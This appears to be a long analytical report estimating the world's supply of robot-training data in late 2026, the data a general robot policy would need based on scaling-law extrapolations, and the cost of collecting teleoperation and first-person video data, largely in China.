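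Private robot data are harder to count because companies disclose them selectively. Physical Intelligence had about 10,000 hours for its first model, π0, which is probably close to what Goldberg meant by one year. A training base in Beijing with more than 150 robots says it has delivered nearly 30,000 hours (Zhang, 2026, *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*). Goldberg's editorial also mentions a much larger collection, the 22 years of data that Ambi's machines recorded while sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg presumably left it out of the comparison because it covers so few tasks.

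Wearable gripper data already exceed open robot data in volume. The largest open collection is RealOmni-Open, with over 13,000 hours of two-handed household work, according to *RxBrain* (2026). Ye and colleagues mention another 16,151 hours used for a model called AIRoA-0, and about 1,000 hours that accompany the household robot data of Xu and colleagues. Together, these collections are much smaller than Generalist AI's half a million hours, most of which nobody outside the company can inspect.

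First-person video is even more plentiful. In 2021 the biggest collection, Ego4D, had 3,670 hours. Egocentric-100K passed 100,000 hours in 2025, and the simulation company Lightwheel released another 100,000 this autumn (Paxton, 2026, *Ep#102*). In November, the chip maker NVIDIA opened 100,000 hours of Human-1M and kept the other 900,000 private (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). The last three public releases total 300,000 hours, about twelve times the hours of open robot data.

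There is more web video than all other data combined. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video (about 307 million hours). Li, in a blog post, puts the whole internet at roughly a billion hours.

| Collection | Date | Hours | Kind | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | not totalled | Robot, many types | Public | Ye and colleagues |
| DROID | 2024 | 350 | Teleoperation | Public | Allshire and colleagues |
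| AgiBot World Beta | 2025 | 2,976 | Teleoperation | Public | Ye and colleagues |
| ABC-130K | June 2026 | 3,591 | Teleoperation | Public | Ye and colleagues |
| AIRoA MoMa 5k | Nov 2026 | 5,025 | Robot | Public | *AIRoA MoMa* |
| π0 training data | 2024 | about 10,000 | Robot | Private, reported | Wing VC |
| Beijing training base | Sept 2026 | nearly 30,000 | Robot | Operator's figure | Zhang |
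| Ambi package sorters | 2025 | about 193,000 | Robots at work | Company figure | Goldberg |
| RealOmni-Open | 2025 | over 13,000 | Wearable gripper | Public | *RxBrain* |
| AIRoA-0 | by Nov 2026 | 16,151 | Wearable gripper | Developers' figure | Ye and colleagues |
| Generalist AI | April 2026 | 500,000 | Recording devices and robots | Company figure | Generalist AI |
| Egocentric-100K | 2025 | 100,405 | First-person video | Public | Ye and colleagues |
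| EgoSuite-Open100K | Sept 2026 | 100,000 | First-person video | Public | Paxton |
| Human-1M, open part | Nov 2026 | 100,000 | First-person video with hand tracking | Public | O’Shei |
| Human-1M, remainder | Nov 2026 | 900,000 | First-person video with hand tracking | Company figure | O’Shei |
| HumanNet | 2026 | 967,000 | First- and third-person video | Developers' figure | Ye and colleagues |
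| YouTube | 2025 | about 307 million | Web video | Viewable, unlabelled | Goldberg |

### From raw hours to usable hours

Requiring action labels reduces the count most. It excludes all web video, since Goldberg regards recovering precise finger and object motion from ordinary footage as a grand challenge that nobody will solve in the foreseeable future. Among first-person datasets, Egocentric-100K lacks hand poses, so a developer would have to estimate them. Human-1M tracks the head and hands throughout, which makes translation to a robot feasible, but O'Shei notes that video of hands lacks joint torques, touch and the limits of any particular gripper. A strict count of hours with recorded robot or gripper motion therefore excludes all of this video. The video still has value, but how many robot hours it counts for depends on how well the human motion translates to a robot.

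Adding up published totals can also count the same recordings more than once. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) assembles over 11,000 hours from nine open datasets, and the 10,208 hours that Ye and colleagues checked come from six families of open datasets. Both collections contain AgiBot World and the Galaxea household data, and both include simulated robots as well as real ones. Adding their totals to those of the original datasets would count some recordings three times. Other releases improve old recordings without adding new ones. DROID-3D, for example, supplies depth estimates for more than 70,000 existing DROID trajectories. SharpaDex, a collection of 28,993 demonstrations, comes in two file formats that could be mistaken for separate data.

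Automatic checks for faulty signals seem to remove very little data. Ye and colleagues removed 1.3%, and RxBrain kept 180 of about 184 hours of recordings made with small, low-cost robot arms.

Published sizes for DROID differ, probably because some counts include failed attempts. Ye and colleagues list 76,000 trajectories and 350 hours, whereas the Qwen report gives about 95,000 trajectories and 500 hours. The larger version probably includes failures and other material that was removed from the smaller one. If so, curation kept about 70% of the recorded time. A policy trained only to copy its data would copy the failures too, but failures can be useful when they are labelled. ArmnetBench, a smaller release, deliberately includes 2,288 failures among 3,118 attempts by trained policies, with each attempt labelled by outcome.

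Teams also drop whole datasets. The Qwen developers kept only three subsets of Open X-Embodiment, about 600 hours, which they considered high quality. If Potter is right about teleoperation data, companies probably discard a lot as well, but nobody seems to have published how much.

The loss from narrow variety is the hardest to quantify. Two sites produced 91% of the trajectories in AIRoA MoMa 5k. In the related collection that its developers used for training, restocking bottles accounts for 1,602 hours and retrieving items that have fallen inside a shelf for another 2,222. The thousandth hour of bottle restocking surely improves a general policy less than the first, but it still has some value, and a company that restocks bottles might want that data. Ambi's 22 years present the same difficulty in a more extreme form.

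The imbalance also exists across datasets, which Ye and colleagues find are concentrated on short tasks with little contact, such as picking something up and putting it down. Data on industrial assembly, which needs precise control of force, are scarce. Generalist AI reports that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence is thin. Across eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and collection methods, errors in predicting the next action differed by less than 5%.

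### A range for late 2026

This estimate starts from the hours of motion recorded by robots or instrumented grippers. Open robot datasets hold about 25,000 hours, the disclosed private robot collections 40,000, and the gripper collections other than Generalist AI's about 30,000. Generalist AI had 500,000 hours in April and would have about 850,000 now if it had kept adding 10,000 a week. The total is therefore 600,000 to 950,000 raw hours, excluding Ambi's package-sorting data because they are so specialised.

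DROID suggests that at most about 70% of this is usable. Repetition and narrow variety should lower the share, and 30% seems a reasonable lower bound, though that is a judgement. These shares give roughly **200,000 to 700,000 usable hours** worldwide. Li cites an estimate of about 300,000 hours from the investment firm Bessemer, which falls within this range. The upper end is less certain, because any large undisclosed private collections would raise it.

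In Goldberg's terms, the range is 23 to 80 years of data, about 1,000 to 4,000 times less than the 86,000 years of reading. No developer has access to all of this data, and most of it probably belongs to one company. The open robot and gripper datasets total about 40,000 raw hours, so a newcomer relying on public data would have only 10,000 to 30,000 usable hours.

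## Estimating how much data a general robot policy needs

Nobody has built a robot policy that works reliably in any home, so estimates of the data required are extrapolations. Researchers train policies on larger and larger datasets, measure how performance improves, and extend the curve. The most useful curve so far comes from AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. Plausible extensions of it suggest that a policy would need 4 million to 130 million hours of robot data to succeed in 90% of its attempts at short everyday tasks in unfamiliar places. The range is wide because the measurements stop at 30,000 hours.

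### Measuring a scaling law for a policy

A researcher starts with one large dataset and draws smaller pools from it, each nested inside the next and with the same mix of tasks and robots. They train a separate policy on each pool with the same recipe, then give all the policies the same test. Plotted against the logarithm of the hours, the results often fall close to a line. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) fits its success rates with

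$$SR = a + b\,\log_{10} H$$

where $SR$ is the success rate, $H$ the hours of pretraining data and $b$ the gain from each tenfold increase. Going from 100 hours to 1,000 should therefore help as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, though the second step takes a hundred times as many new hours.

The comparison isolates the effect of data only if everything else stays fixed, which is hard to arrange. One pass over ten times as many hours of data takes ten times as much compute, so the researcher must either use more compute for the larger pool or train on the smaller pool more than once.

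Prediction error is the easiest thing to measure because it needs no robot. The researcher holds back some recordings and checks how far the policy's predicted actions are from the demonstrator's. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compares policies this way after pretraining them on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of about 20,000 hours of wearable gripper data. The error fell with every increase in data, and the amount of data made more difference than the size of the model, which ranged from 2 billion to 10 billion parameters.

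A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes more tasks. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that lower error often didn't come with a higher success rate, and *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same in simulation. One likely reason is that an error of a few millimetres in mid-air counts as much towards the average as the same error during a grasp. A policy also scores badly if it folds the towel differently from the demonstration but equally well.

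*UniWAM* (2026) found closer agreement between prediction error and success on real robots. As pretraining grew from 250 to 5,000 hours, prediction error fell with the logarithm of the hours, and success rose. So prediction error may be a good guide to success across large changes in dataset size but may not help much in choosing between similar policies. A forecaster still can't convert it directly into a success rate.

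Success in a familiar setting is also a poor predictor of success in a new home. For one of the two model designs in *Open-HumanWAM*, as pretraining on first-person video grew from 100 to 50,000 hours, success stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% in familiar scenes but rose from 49.1% to 73.2% in unfamiliar ones. Testing only in familiar scenes would have made 100 hours look like enough. A general policy has to work in new places, so estimates of how much data it needs should use tests in new places.

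### Variety against volume

The 2024 study by Lin and colleagues is the classic evidence that an hour of demonstrations in a new place helps a robot policy more than another hour in a place already covered. The team used hand-held grippers to demonstrate two tasks, pouring water and setting a computer mouse on its mat. They used up to 32 places and 32 objects, with about 120 demonstrations for each, and tested the trained policies on a real robot only with places or objects that were not in the training data.

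Scores improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, and policies trained on half of the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them. The team then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place, for towel folding and again for unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places.

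Scaling up this recipe gives a surprisingly small data requirement. At an assumed 20 seconds each, 1,600 demonstrations take about nine hours. If a home robot needed 10,000 such skills and learned each one separately, the total would be about 90,000 hours. But this estimate extrapolates from just two short tasks, and the figure of 10,000 skills is a guess. Each policy also performed only one task, so it did not have to interpret instructions. The calculation suggests that carefully choosing the places and objects used in demonstrations could reduce the data needed, but it is weaker evidence that 90,000 hours would be enough.

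If more variety is unavailable, a developer can train on the same recordings again. In *Mind to Hand*, the Astribot Team (2025) tested how much this helps a two-armed robot. With model size held fixed, the data-constrained law that Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to repeated text closely matched the prediction errors the team measured on its teleoperated pick-and-place recordings. Variety also helped when the team altered the lighting and viewpoint of the test images. A policy trained on the original images did badly on these, while one trained on altered images did much better.

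This law describes prediction error on one family of tasks, so it doesn't show how many hours of data a general policy needs. It also may not hold everywhere. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, the policies trained on the two smallest pools, about 2,500 and 5,000 hours, improved at first and then got worse with more training, a sign of overfitting. Under the data-constrained law, repeated data becomes less useful but never harmful. Robot developers therefore can't assume that repeating their data will help as much as repeating text did.

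### AgiBot's experiment

*GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for estimating how much data a policy needs, because it tested success on real robots in new scenes while varying the amount of data a hundredfold. The policy has two main parts. A visual planner, a kind of world model, predicts how the scene should look over the next few seconds, and a second network works out which actions would produce that result.

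The test has 100 short tasks, such as picking up a stapler, folding a towel, pouring beans into a cup and unzipping a pencil case. The scenes, lighting and particular objects were absent from the training data, and the policies had no extra training on the test tasks. However, the training data contain at least a few hours of nearly every kind of action in the test. Each figure below is based on 1,000 attempts, ten per task.

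| Hours of labelled data | Success on the G1-OP robot | Success on the G2-90D robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

G1-OP supplied more than half of the labelled data and G2-90D less than 2%, so much of G2-90D's improvement must have come from recordings of other robots. Chance is unlikely to explain the trend, because the standard error on each success rate is about 1.5 percentage points and the last increase on G1-OP was 16.8 points.

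The hours in the table cover only fully labelled recordings, but all four policies started from the same pretrained parts. The visual planner had trained on 39,000 hours of video with instructions, including first-person video of people, and the action network on 32,000 hours of trajectories, including failed attempts and recordings from robots at work. The training data also included simulation and open robot datasets. A policy trained on only 300 hours would presumably have done worse than the "300-hour" policy in the table, so the curve is probably flatter than one for all the data together.

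Compute also varied, because each policy trained for one pass over its pool or until the compute budget ran out. Policies with larger pools probably trained for longer, in which case some of the gain came from the extra compute. But if the largest run stopped before seeing all of its data, 44.1% is too low an estimate for 30,000 hours of data. These two errors would bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the published results don't show which is larger.

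The average also combines very different results for different skills. The policy trained on 30,000 hours succeeded in 76.7% of attempts at wiping surfaces, for which it had 824 hours of data, but only 3.3% of attempts at sweeping, for which it had 65 hours. The data included 16 hours of operating zips, and none of the 240 attempts across both robots and all four policies succeeded. Across 19 groups of skills, the correlation between hours of data and success was 0.80 on a logarithmic scale.

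Some of that correlation may arise because collectors record easy skills most often. *GE-Act 2.0* argues that difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since most skills also improved as their own data grew. For example, setting fallen bottles and cups upright never worked with up to 5,000 hours in the pool, but succeeded 30% of the time with 30,000 hours. That argument is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation is due to difficulty.

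*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend with a different model and purely teleoperated data from nine types of two-armed robot. Success kept rising as the pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. But on a separate set of 100 tasks, the policy succeeded only 16.9% of the time, even after training on 130 demonstrations of each task. AgiBot's policy succeeded 44.1% of the time on its own test tasks without training on demonstrations of them. Most of that gap is probably because the 100 tasks were harder, so a figure like 90% success is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers.

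The studies differ in what they fed their policies as well as in what they measured:

| Study | What the training pool contains | Amount varied | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Hand-held gripper data, one task at a time | 1 to 32 places or objects | Score in new places or with new objects |
| *Mind to Hand* | Teleoperation of one robot, pick-and-place | Repeated passes over one dataset | Prediction error |
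| Wu and colleagues | Teleoperation of nine types of robot | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Success after training on each task |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Wearable gripper data | About 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Prediction error |
| *UniWAM* | Robot data, with or without first-person video | 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data | Prediction error and success on robots |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | Labelled robot data, added to parts pretrained on video and trajectories | 300 to 30,000 hours | Success in new scenes, with no training on the test tasks |
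| *Open-HumanWAM* | First-person video | 100 to 50,000 hours | Success in familiar and new scenes |

Only two experiments, AgiBot's and Wu and colleagues', measured success on real robots with more than 5,000 hours of robot data, and only AgiBot's did so without first training on the test tasks. The extrapolation therefore rests mostly on four data points from one company.

### Extending the curve

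From 300 to 30,000 hours is two tenfold increases, and success on G1-OP rose by 27.0 points, or 13.5 points for each. Getting from 44.1% to 90% takes another 45.9 points. At the average rate, the need is

$$30{,}000 \times 10^{\,45.9/13.5} \approx 75\ \text{million hours}$$

Success rose faster in the last step, by 16.8 points as data increased from 5,000 to 30,000 hours. That sixfold increase is about 0.78 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the rate was 21.6 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, success would reach 90% at 4 million hours. The same four measurements therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of 19, depending on whether the faster improvement continues.

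Both calculations assume a straight line, which eventually passes 100%, so neither can hold indefinitely. Success on a single task tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero until the policy can do every part of the task, rises quickly, and then flattens as only rare failures remain. Successes at uncapping a pen rose from zero in ten attempts with 5,000 hours of data to eight in ten with 30,000 hours.

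The usual way to draw an S-curve is to assume that the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the success rate, rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in data. The logit is −0.24 at a success rate of 44.1% and 2.20 at 90%. AgiBot's policies gained an average of 0.67 per tenfold increase, and at that rate they would reach 90% at about 130 million hours. At the 0.95 rate of the last step, they would reach it at about 11 million. An S-curve is steepest at 50%, so AgiBot measured its latest gain close to the steepest part of the curve. The estimate of 4 million hours, which extends the success rate itself in a straight line, is therefore probably optimistic.

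| How the curve continues | Rate of gain | Hours for 75% | Hours for 90% | Hours for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Average | 6 million | 75 million | 350 million |
| Straight line | Latest | 0.8 million | 4 million | 10 million |
| S-curve | Average | 3 million | 130 million | 480 billion |
| S-curve | Latest | 0.8 million | 11 million | 3.5 billion |
| Power law in the failure rate | Latest | 7 million | 3.7 billion | No realistic amount |

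The last row assumes that each tenfold increase in data removes a fixed share of the remaining failures. AgiBot's four data points fit this curve worst and the S-curve best, but four points are too few to rule out any of the curves.

Averaging over many tasks also makes it harder to extrapolate from the curve. Even with 30,000 hours of data, the policy never succeeded at 24 of the 100 tasks on G1-OP. If it became perfect at the other 76, the average would still be only 76%. To reach 90%, it has to learn some of those 24, and the curve so far shows little about how much data that takes.

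If the policy lacks practice at particular skills, collecting data on those skills would be far cheaper than making the whole dataset hundreds of times larger. Across the 19 groups, a tenfold increase in a skill's own hours was associated with a gain of 1.94 logit units, at least twice the rate of the overall curve. At that rate, 18 times as much data on every skill would raise 44.1% to 90% and bring the total to about 540,000 hours. This total is probably too low, because the easy skills in the comparison exaggerate the effect of data.

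G2-90D has little data of its own in the mixture. The straight-line method gives an estimate of 32 billion to 136 billion hours of the same mixture for 90% success on that robot. In practice, a developer who wanted to use G2-90D would record more data on it. The estimates of 4 million and 75 million hours therefore assume a dataset in which the target robot, or something close to it, is well represented.

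### Precision and the last few per cent

Finer tasks take more data, and the increase can be enormous. Xu and colleagues, in the precision study, trained policies in simulation to push a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance from 10 mm down to 4 mm. At each clearance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, $N$:

$$1 - SR \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.72 for the peg with 10 mm of clearance and 0.19 for the peg with 4 mm. Halving the failure rate therefore takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations for the loose peg and 38 times as many for the tight one.

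The team also fitted a law for how the need grows as the clearance, $P$, shrinks:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is a limit that the policy can approach but never reach. The required number of demonstrations grows without bound as $P$ approaches $c$. In the basic setup the limit was 2.35 mm. Removing the robot's wrist camera raised it to 3.85 mm.

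Changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator, a scripted program, made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. Its replacement went straight in and succeeded about half the time, but the researchers kept only the successes, which gave the policy less ambiguous examples to copy. For precise tasks, a better camera or a cleaner technique may therefore achieve precision that no realistic amount of extra data could.

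The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. All the experiments took place in simulation, each point came from a single training run, and the researchers had to extrapolate some of the demonstration counts behind the second law. In another task, rolling a ball to a target, more data hardly helped until they enlarged the network. A developer who saw that flat curve might have blamed the data, even though the model was too small. Still, some of AgiBot's 24 failed tasks, such as plugging into a power strip or working a zip, may be close to a limit of this kind.

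Higher reliability similarly requires more data. On the S-curve, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% takes hundreds or thousands of times more data, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the requirement by about as much again. If general pretraining were the only way to improve a policy, robots that fail less than once in a hundred attempts would be out of reach.

Developers already exceed 99% success by narrowing the job. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, AgiBot reported 99.99% success over nearly 65,000 operations on one electronics production line, according to 董's Chinese news article *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青：先跨过数据、表征与闭环“三堵墙”*. The chief scientist of Dyna Robotics told the same forum that one or two hours of post-training data were enough for its robots to repeat jobs such as cutting celery. These are the companies' own figures for single tasks. They suggest that the last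 few per cent will come mostly from adapting robots to each job, so pretraining data needs should be estimated for a good starting point, such as 90% success.

### Estimates from the industry

The best-known estimate came from Yao Maoqing, an AgiBot partner, who said at the same forum that robots would need on the order of 100 million hours of data to have their "ChatGPT moment". By that, 董 reports, Yao meant a robot that works out of the box, follows open-ended instructions and completes common everyday tasks 70% to 80% of the time. The article doesn't explain how Yao reached this number, and it doesn't limit the hours to robot recordings. Yao runs a data company that AgiBot spun out, and so has a commercial interest in large estimates.

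On a straight line or an S-curve, AgiBot's own results reach 75% success at 0.8 million to 6 million hours, 17 to 130 times less than Yao's 100 million. Longer tasks could account for the difference, because AgiBot tested single actions, while an everyday chore combines several. If a chore has four steps and each succeeds or fails independently, finishing it 75% of the time takes 93% success at each step. On the S-curve, that takes 28 million to 500 million hours, a range that includes Yao's estimate. The estimate is therefore consistent with the experiment, but there is no sign that Yao worked it out this way.

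Analogies with language models give similar estimates. It Can Think calculated that matching Llama 2's training text would take 6,300 robot-years, or roughly 55 million hours, before any allowance for wasted time. The agreement is weak support because the target was based on Llama 2's training data, not on anything about robots. Using Llama 3 instead would raise the estimate by a factor of 7.5.

Some estimates are much larger. In *具身智能的数据墙*, an article on a Chinese technology site, 钟 (2026) puts the need at around 100 billion hours and attributes this to industry estimates, without naming a source or a method. That many hours would match Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens only if one token were worth 24 seconds of robot data. Reaching about 98% success on the slower S-curve could conceivably take that much data, but the article doesn't state a target, so its figure can't serve as evidence.

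At the other extreme, Zhang Lihua, a Fudan University professor who founded a robotics company, estimates that developers worldwide want about 1.2 million hours of high-quality data for their current research (管 and 张, *数据短缺,具身智能遭遇“成长的烦恼”*, a Chinese newspaper article). A general policy may need far more.

### A range for the need

The straight lines and S-curves give an estimate of **4 million to 130 million hours** of labelled robot data for a policy that succeeds in about 90% of its attempts at short everyday tasks in new places, before any training on the particular job. This assumes that the target robot is well represented in the data and that the policy is also pretrained on video and other trajectories. The range excludes the skill-by-skill estimate of 540,000 hours and the power-law estimate of 3.7 billion hours, which are possible but less likely.

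The choice of tasks is probably the largest source of error, followed by the shape of the curve. Chores with several steps or fine tolerances would require as much data as the top of the range or more, while a robot that only had to pick things up and put them away could manage with far less. A single well-run experiment at 300,000 hours would considerably reduce the uncertainty about the curve.

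Better methods could lower the whole range. In *Open-HumanWAM*, changing the model's design raised success in new scenes from 25.2% to 49.1% with the same 100 hours of first-person video. The original design would have needed nearly 30 times as much video for the same gain. AgiBot's curve describes one design from 2026, and a few improvements of this size would change the estimate more than any choice about how to extend the curve.

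## Pricing an hour of data and the pace of collection

At late-2026 Chinese prices, 100 million hours of processed first-person video would cost 60 to 80 billion yuan, or $9 to 12 billion. Investors have put about that much into humanoid robot startups this year. The same number of teleoperated hours would cost about as much at current prices, but China's existing training sites would need about 20 years to record them, even on a generous estimate. Most published prices come from China, the first country to build such sites on a large scale.

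### What an hour of teleoperation costs

Goldberg has complained that eight hours of this tedious work yields only eight hours of data, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*. The actual yield is lower, because operators spend much of a shift resetting the scene and repeating failed attempts.

*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), from the newsletter Inside China's Machine, calculates the cost of a robot-hour from the disclosures of two Chinese robot makers, Leju and AgiBot. Leju's stock-exchange filing gives an average price of 308,100 yuan for the humanoids it sold in 2025. Spread over a three-year life, that comes to 281 yuan a day, whether or not the robot records anything. Operators earn 21 to 26 yuan an hour, and AgiBot assigns at least one to each robot, sometimes with a second person to reset the scene.

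The cost per hour then depends on how much usable data a robot produces in a day, and AgiBot's figures lead to two very different estimates. Trajectories in its open dataset average 10.7 seconds. A reporter who visited AgiBot's facility in 2025 saw one station, a mock drinks shop, record about 200 trajectories a day, or about 36 minutes of data. But the whole facility, with about 100 robots, had collected just over a million trajectories in nine months, or 6.6 minutes per robot per day.

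Other estimates are much higher. *谁在赚机器人的「学费」？* (降噪NoNoise, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, estimates that an eight-hour shift produces 2 to 3 usable hours of data. The last row below combines that output with the newsletter's wages and robot price.

| Usable data per robot per day | Labour per usable hour | Robot per usable hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 minutes (AgiBot's average) | 1,431 to 2,244 yuan | 2,555 yuan | 3,990 to 4,800 yuan |
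| 36 minutes (one busy station) | 265 to 416 yuan | 473 yuan | 740 to 890 yuan |
| 2 to 3 hours | 56 to 104 yuan | 94 to 141 yuan | 150 to 245 yuan |

The market price for teleoperated data is 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. At that price, AgiBot would lose heavily on each hour at its average output, but might just cover these two costs at the busy station's output. The newsletter treats the average as more reliable and concludes that the business probably loses money. That seems too pessimistic for 2026, because the average includes the facility's start-up period and the calculation assumes that AgiBot had recorded little beyond what it published. The estimate of the busy station's output may also be too low, since making a drink could easily take longer than 10.7 seconds.

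The site adds to the cost. *具身智能训练场研究报告*, a report on robot training sites by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), puts the cost of building a site of several thousand square metres at tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan, with robots the largest item. In its worked example, a 50-million-yuan site produces 100,000 hours a year and takes over three years to pay for itself, even if it sells every hour. If that site had 100 robots at Leju's price, about 19 million yuan would be left for mock rooms, computers and other equipment. Spread over three years, that 19 million would add 60 to 90 yuan to each usable hour if each robot produced 2 to 3 usable hours a day, bringing the total to 210 to 330 yuan an hour. CAICT cites a similar figure from the research firm IT Juzi of about 275 yuan an hour for a large operation, including labour, equipment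 and premises. Small operations can pay several thousand.

Rejected takes account for part of the gap between hours worked and hours of data. At a training site in Shandong province, a 30-second take counts in full if it meets the standard and otherwise not at all. The rules are getting stricter. A team leader at a Beijing centre told 中国新闻周刊 (*缺口超过99％，全国都在“火爆”上马*, 2026) that a robot used to be allowed a second or third try at grasping an object. Now it has to succeed the first time, and any hesitation or tremor voids the whole recording.

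None of these sums includes labelling, and nobody seems to have published a separate price for it. Labelling robot data should cost less than labelling video, because a robot records its own actions and annotators mainly have to divide each recording into steps and describe them.

### What an hour of video costs

Recording the video is the cheap part of collecting data. Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in Shandong, earns 20 yuan an hour for filming her chores six hours a day, according to the technology news site Rest of World. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a clothing factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear head cameras while they work.

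The advertised pay can be misleading. Maniformer, AgiBot's data subsidiary, promoted a crowdsourcing app at 45 yuan an hour, but the base rate is 20 yuan and the rest is a bonus for people who record a lot in a day. One contributor, 易, filmed about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores. The platform approved a little over 20 minutes, and 易 earned less than 10 yuan. Contributors also rent the camera for 19 to 39 yuan a day, so someone who films for only an hour may lose money.

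Processing footage into training data costs much more than capturing it. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 to process, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that sells first-person video, said in an interview (钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*) that its system tracks the hands to within millimetres, describes each action in words and indexes the video by content, and that people then check the results. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* describes the processing as labour-intensive and says the growth in data is increasing demand for computing.

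易 found that data recorded without a robot sells for only 100 to 300 yuan an hour, which seems inconsistent with the expert's estimates, but these are probably different products. CAICT gives a price of around 100 yuan for simple, uncustomised data, and much of the 500 to 700 yuan presumably pays for reconstructing movements and meeting a particular buyer's requirements.

Maxinsights' figures provide a rough check on the expert's total of 600 to 800 yuan an hour. The company expects annual recurring revenue of about $250 million in 2026, can collect up to 450,000 hours a month, and has added about 1.8 million hours since the start of the year. Dividing the revenue by the hours it could collect in a full year at peak capacity gives about 310 yuan an hour, and dividing it by the hours added gives about 940. The expert's total falls between these, but this is weak confirmation because the revenue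 is a forecast and Maxinsights may sell some recordings more than once.

### Sites, neighbourhoods and factories

China had more than 70 training sites in operation by the end of June 2026, and another 46 under construction or planned, according to CAICT. At these sites, operators practise with robots in copies of homes, shops, warehouses and production lines. Interact Analysis, a market research firm that 降噪NoNoise cites, had counted 64 sites in operation two months earlier, at least 13 of them with more than 100 robots.

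Much of the money for data collection is public. Local governments ordered over a billion yuan's worth of data-collection robots in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?*. Leju got 45% of the revenue from its main humanoid from buyers who wanted robots for data collection, and its filing lists municipal development companies among these buyers. Some local governments ask the robot makers to buy back the resulting data, which suggests these governments doubt anyone else will buy it.

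The Shijingshan centre in Beijing was the largest in China when it opened in 2025. It covers 10,000 square metres and has 16 mock settings, according to Beijing Shijingshan's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). About 100 robots work there, and one team leader manages ten workstations with ten robots and ten operators. The leader can fold a cardboard box in two or three minutes but needed 14 hours to do the same job with a robot. It took seven months to go from those recordings to a robot that could fold the box unaided.

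Collecting video doesn't require such a building. In April the retailer JD.com announced a plan to collect 10 million hours in two years, using up to 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people. It is working with the local government in the city of Suqian on a "data collection neighbourhood" where residents film their housework, and has also recruited workers at a care home and a kiwifruit farm. If all 600,000 people took part, each would need to record only about 17 hours. At Gao's pace of six hours a day, fewer than 3,000 people working 300 days a year could record all 10 million hours in two years, though about twice as many would be needed if the platform rejected half the footage. A large workforce is probably more useful for adding variety in homes and jobs than for adding hours.

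US companies tend to send data collection to countries with lower wages. Human Archive has signed up more than 120 companies in India, including factories, hotels and building firms, whose workers wear head cameras, wrist cameras and touch-sensing gloves. Maxinsights has about 4,000 collectors around the world. The humanoid maker Figure recruits the public through an app called Index, which had received 37.5 million clips from 112 countries by October. Figure had paid contributors $15 million by early September, or roughly 40 cents a clip, though the clip count is from a slightly later date.

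Filming at home or at work can also expose private information. Recordings may contain faces, phone screens or a factory's production methods, and CAICT says that sites have to mask sensitive material. *AoE Always on Egocentric* (Yang, 2026) describes a phone app that lets people cut out frames and makes them approve each clip before uploading it. These controls help someone filming their own kitchen more than a sewing worker whose employer handed out the cameras. 易 found that many workers at the clothing factory gave little thought to where the video would end up. Factory owners sometimes object more than workers do, and a data supplier in Dongguan told Rest of World that some refuse because they think the equipment will slow people down.

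### Uneven quality and limited resale

In *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), robot makers told Yicai Global that suppliers' data varies in quality. The head of one robot maker, Unbounded Dynamics, said that collection sites lack the complexity of real factories and shops. Figure also tried outside suppliers, and built Index after finding that they could rarely provide enough scale, variety and quality together.

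Recordings that look fine to a person can still harm a policy. 降噪NoNoise describes an experiment in which a robot from the robotics company XDOF folded a T-shirt in 20 out of 20 attempts. The team then added demonstrations in which the operator had successfully folded the shirt, but the robot's success fell to 2 out of 20 and later to zero. The added recordings contained pauses, second grasps and unnecessary adjustments, and the policy copied them. A supplier that checks only whether the shirt ends up folded would approve all of these recordings.

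This is why buyers and sellers disagree about how many hours of data have been sold. A recording may be complete and undamaged but not work with the buyer's training software, and one that does work may not improve the buyer's robot. Buyers want that improvement but pay by the hour, and they have few ways to check what they are getting before they buy.

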